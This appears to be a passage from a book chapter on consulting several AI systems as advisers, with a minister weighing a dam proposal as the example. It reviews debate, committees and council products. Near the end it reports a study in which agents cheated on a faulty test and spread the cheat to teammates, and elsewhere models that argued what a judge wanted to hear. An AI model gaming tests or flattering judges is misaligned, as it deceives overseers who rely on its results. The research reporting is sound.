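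Comparing the two systems' advice also wouldn't reveal an option that both had missed. Both might list the same three choices, to accept, refuse or renegotiate, when he could get nearly as much electricity by repairing the old transmission lines. Because the lists matched, they would seem complete. Someone who works on the transmission lines would be more likely than a third AI system to mention the repairs.

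Finally, both systems may rate the company's polished proposal above the engineer's memo, partly because AI helped to write it. The minister could ask one of them to rewrite both documents in the same style before comparing them, but this might soften the engineer's objections. He would do better to list her factual claims himself and ask each system what evidence there is against them.

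## Arranging AI systems as rival advocates

The minister in the last example read each system's advice separately and compared the answers himself. He could also have had the systems argue with each other, or let them read one another's answers and agree on a recommendation. These arrangements differ in what information the systems share and in who decides when they disagree.

### Three ways to consult several systems

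The simplest arrangement is to collect an answer from each system, as the minister did, without showing it the others' answers. He has to compare the answers himself, but no system can cause another to abandon a correct answer.

In a debate, the minister tells one AI system to argue for the dam and another to argue against it. Both write an opening statement, then read and reply to each other's statements, usually for two or three rounds. A judge, who can be the minister or another AI system, reads the whole exchange and decides. The debaters should write each round at the same time, because *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that when debaters took turns, an AI judge favoured whichever side spoke second.

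The systems can also work as a committee. Each writes an answer, reads the others' answers and revises its own. After a few rounds, a vote or another system produces the final recommendation. A system that has misread the flood records can correct itself this way. But it can also abandon a correct reading because the others disagree, and the minister, who sees only the last round, can't tell which happened.

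### Products and officials

In late 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a small program called LLM Council. According to VentureBeat, the program sends a question to four models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which answer separately. Each model then ranks the others' answers for accuracy and insight, with the names removed. Finally, a model that Karpathy calls the chairman writes the reply, using the question, the answers and the rankings. Karpathy describes the program, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council*, as an alternative to asking a single favourite provider.

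The AI search company Perplexity launched a similar feature, Model Council, in February 2026. It sends a question to three leading models, and another model combines their answers and shows where they agree and conflict. Product Hunt's launch notice, *Model Council in Perplexity*, advertises a "higher-confidence answer". The conflicts are probably the more useful part, since models that make the same errors can agree on a wrong answer.

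Some people build several advisers out of one model. In *Why consensus is not verification*, Engelland (2026) describes Adrian and Elara, two AI advisers that Zafar Khan of Thomson Reuters made by giving the same model different priorities. They reached different conclusions about a business deal. Such advisers can ask different questions, but they know and misremember the same facts. Engelland warns that agreement between models may only reflect shared blind spots, yet ends the article by treating agreement between AI advisers as a reason to proceed.

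In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he often used ChatGPT and the French service LeChat for a second opinion, asking questions such as "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" Critics replied that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT, and experts worried about false answers and about state information reaching an American company (Min, 2025, *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*).

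Asking for the opposite view is sensible, because a flattering system might otherwise leave out the objections. But Kristersson did not say that he compared the two systems' answers. His press secretary said that he used them as a sounding board and that no security-sensitive information went into them. Keeping such information out reduces the risk of leaks, but it also prevents the systems from checking confidential reports.

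### Debate before a judge

AI researchers have studied debate mainly as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two systems take turns making short statements, and that a person then decide which system gave the most true and useful information.

This helps because an opponent can show the judge where to look. Suppose one system claims that the dam will cost less than 500 million. The minister can't check the whole estimate, but the opposing system can pick the item that looks most understated, such as the foundations, and then the weakest figure in it, such as the price of cement. The minister then has to check only one number. Irving and colleagues draw an analogy with the theory of computation. They argue that perfect debaters would let a judge with limited time answer any question in a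 class called PSPACE, which includes working out who wins many kinds of board game. Without a debate, the judge could answer only questions in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

"AI Safety via Debate" describes a test of the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture, and it identified 59.4 per cent of the digits. When two debaters chose the pixels, one of them arguing for a wrong digit, the judge identified 88.9 per cent.

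Real debaters aren't perfect, and some errors have no single weak point. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which debaters defended wrong answers with long, complicated chains of argument that their opponents couldn't rebut simply, a problem it calls "obfuscated arguments." A cost estimate could similarly be wrong because of two hundred slightly optimistic assumptions, and checking just one, such as the price of cement, would not reveal much.

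Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with arguments in words. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story, but a tool confirmed whether each quotation really came from it. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, whom the researchers had told to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. Here is how often the judges chose correctly:

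| Judge | No adviser | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers also made the advisers more persuasive, for instance by generating up to sixteen versions of an argument and keeping the most convincing. AI judges became less accurate when a lone adviser became more persuasive, but more accurate when both debaters did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to lone advisers, because those in the experiment defended the wrong answer half the time, which few real advisers do. The judges also had confirmed quotations that neither side could forge, and a minister often lacks such evidence.

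### When a weaker judge gains, and when persuasion wins

Debate helped Khan's judges partly because only the debaters knew the story. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes from earlier research that when debaters have no such hidden information, debate does not significantly outperform asking the weak AI judge directly.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looks for the conditions under which debate helps. In the tests, one model answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged the answer. Compared with letting the first model defend its answer alone, adding the critic raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of the five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two.

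Where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Elsewhere, the judge tended to summarise what the critic said. When one small OpenAI model judged without a critic, it had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in 16 to 31 per cent. The minister could make the same mistake by reading two fluent arguments about the spillway and no longer checking the drawings.

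Most of the benefit came from the first critique, and further replies hardly changed the verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra reply helped more when the judge was weaker, but that study used debates to train models. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations of models are too few to establish a general rule.

Debate may help people more than AI judges when the subject is unfamiliar. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people choose between two statements about a technology, such as supersonic aircraft, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Accuracy did not improve among people who questioned a single AI adviser, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

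The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The people who read debates started below 50 per cent, so guessing at random afterwards would have raised their score by almost 9 points. With only about ninety people in that group, their final score of 57.6 per cent isn't clearly better than chance.

The AI judges answered most questions correctly without a debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance, and a much smaller Google model's fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Debate can do more harm to a weak judge that is already right most of the time, because half of what it reads argues for the wrong answer.

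Judges are most likely to be persuaded of something false when they have no firm view of their own. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that, in conversations with AI systems, unsure people were as easily persuaded of false claims as of true ones. False claims did relatively worse with people who were already confident of the truth, but those people have less need of advice. Debate doesn't remove the problem. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied 369 people judging debates about detective stories. They found that manipulative rhetoric moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

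### Assigned sides and free critics

An AI debater that argues the side it is assigned resembles a devil's advocate. Experiments with people suggest that sincere dissenters do more than devil's advocates to make a group think. An AI system takes some positions consistently when nobody assigns it one, though it has no career or department to defend. In 2025, Carro and colleagues identified such positions by asking four models the same moral and political questions repeatedly and in different words. They kept 145 questions on which all four gave stable answers.

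The models won more debates when they argued for their own positions. Yet when another AI system compared two arguments by the same model, it rated the one against the model's position as better, especially for clarity and relevance. Both results depend on AI judges, which may share many of the debaters' positions. If the debate judges favored arguments they already agreed with, that could explain why the arguments rated worse won more often.

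Models that could choose a side did not always argue sincerely. When the researchers described a judge whose values conflicted with a model's position, the model tended to argue for what the judge would probably want to hear. If the minister wants a system to choose freely, he should therefore leave his own opinion out of the instructions.

The critics in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues could agree with the answer they were reviewing, which makes their objections more informative. A system that the minister has told to attack the dam will find objections to any dam, so its attack is no evidence that this one is bad. If he instead asks it to report whether the plan is sound, an objection may be evidence of a flaw. As with human advisers, assigning an opponent is most useful when no one sincerely opposes the plan.

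### What contact does to independence

Structured discussion may also take more resources than it is worth. *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) gave 270 questions to five small models and compared four ways of choosing one of their answers. In the simplest, GPT-4o read all five answers and picked the best. In the second, the smaller GPT-4o-mini ranked the answers, and in the third it scored them against several criteria. In the most elaborate, a separate "defender" argued for each answer, and GPT-4o chose a winner after the closing statements.

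The simple choice won 82.5 per cent of the time and the debate 13.8 per cent, although the debate used about two and a half times as much text. But GPT-4o both picked the answer in the simple method and judged which method had won, so its verdicts largely repeated its earlier choices. A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with it in only 68 per cent of cases. The percentages also measure which answers were preferred, not how often each method was correct. Kaushal and Singh's results therefore don't show that the debate was six times worse.

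The panels of AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested in 2026 provide better evidence about contact. The researchers told some judges to start with a true belief about the subject and others with a false one, and let them discuss each debate after reading it. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. In discussions without that requirement, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 26 per cent of the time but corrected a wrong one only 18 per cent of the time.

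Mixed panels did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of judges in seven-member panels of different models from 58 to 64 per cent, and outnumbered judges now gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had also given these judges different personalities, so the mixture of models may not fully explain the improvement. Discussion did not help people, whose accuracy was 63 per cent after they read the debates and 62 per cent after they talked to one another. Combining their separate votes, with more weight for confident people, gave 65 per cent.

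AI systems can pick up behaviour as well as opinions from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty automatic test. Correct programs failed that test, and an agent could pass it only by cheating, for example by writing a program that recognised the test and returned the answer needed to pass. The instructions told agents not to cheat and to report a faulty test.

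Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94 per cent cheated after they saw that the tests had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but agents could still see from the rejected programs how to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 who saw them also cheated.

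Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of twelve networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Early warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. With one cheater in view and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two. Once a cheat had passed the tests, however, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

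Systems asked about a dam could spread a shortcut in the same way. Suppose the minister's office has software that rejects any plan costing more than 500 million. One system gets its plan accepted by leaving out the cost of removing silt from the reservoir. If the others can read the accepted plan, they may leave out that cost too, and the minister will receive four estimates that agree. If they can't read it, at least one may tell him that a plan that includes every cost would exceed the limit.

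The experiments covered only programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. About four-fifths of the agents used the same OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites other researchers who found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a user can't rely on one developer's systems to resist copying them.

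Handing over to a new agent gave some protection against further cheating. Of the agents who had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents who had not. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39 per cent.

### Who acts as custodian

Even if the systems never see one another's work, someone has to word the question, choose the systems and combine the answers. In George's scheme, the custodian, who does not argue for a policy, would do these jobs. On an AI panel, whoever is running the software often does them.

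Suppose the minister has an aide who wants the dam consult the AI systems for him. She asks eight systems how high the dam should be, so none of them discusses moving the lowest houses instead. She then reports only the five answers she likes, in a one-page summary that reduces a serious warning about limestone to "some geological uncertainty". The minister believes he has heard from five independent advisers, but the aide has become his dominant adviser. She is harder to challenge because she seems only to be passing on what the systems said.

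A chairman model has much the same power. In Karpathy's standard setup, Google's Gemini 3 was both a panel member and the chairman, so it helped decide how to use its own answer. A chairman from outside the panel would avoid that conflict, but it might still favour answers similar to those it would have given, as other AI judges do.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* that AI judges also tend to side with the majority even when the minority has better evidence. To counter this, they split each answer into steps, find the first step where the answers diverge, and have a model compare the evidence for each side there. They also trained this model on cases where the majority had been wrong. The method was up to 5 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote and up to 3 points more than an ordinary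 AI judge.

The minister can do something similar by hand. If three systems recommend a small spillway and one recommends a large one, he can ask each for its calculation and look for the first difference. He may find that three used thirty years of river records and the fourth used eighty, and he can then ask a hydrologist about the difference. If the systems' answers had been merged, he might have received a recommendation for a medium spillway with no mention of the records.

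Kaushal and Singh suggest that merging answers loses information because a model may average away the strengths of good answers or prefer style to accuracy. None of their methods blended answers, so their experiment doesn't test this. But the president who received a joint paper from two secretaries also lost information, because the compromise concealed what each of them thought. A minister who keeps the original answers and the exact question that produced them can at least check the summary against the originals.

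### Adding people to the panel

People can make different errors from AI models, as well as know different things. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that used more than 40,000 diagnoses to compare medical professionals with five AI models on over 2,100 written case descriptions. Groups of AI models outperformed 85 per cent of the human diagnosticians on average, but when the models were wrong, people often knew the right diagnosis. Adding one model to a group of people, or one person to a group of models, improved the results, and groups with several of each did best.

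The researchers simulated the groups of doctors and models by combining diagnoses that each member had made separately, so nobody could persuade or intimidate anyone else. In Carro's 2026 study, people talked with two AI systems, and their accuracy rose only from 54 to 57 per cent, which could easily be chance. This doesn't contradict the medical result, because the two systems had instructions to argue for opposite answers and so could not supply two further opinions the way the diagnostic models did.

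One member of the medical research team suggests also using mixed groups for climate policy and disaster response, but the study gives little support for that. Each case had a known correct diagnosis, and the researchers did not examine which treatment to choose or who should pay for it. The participants also had no reason to prefer one diagnosis over another, whereas a chief engineer may want her dam to be built.

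A minister could still use the method for the factual parts of his decision, but not to decide whether the families in the valley should lose their homes to the reservoir. For example, he could ask hydrologists and AI systems to estimate the peak flood separately, before any of them sees the others' figures, and then combine the estimates.
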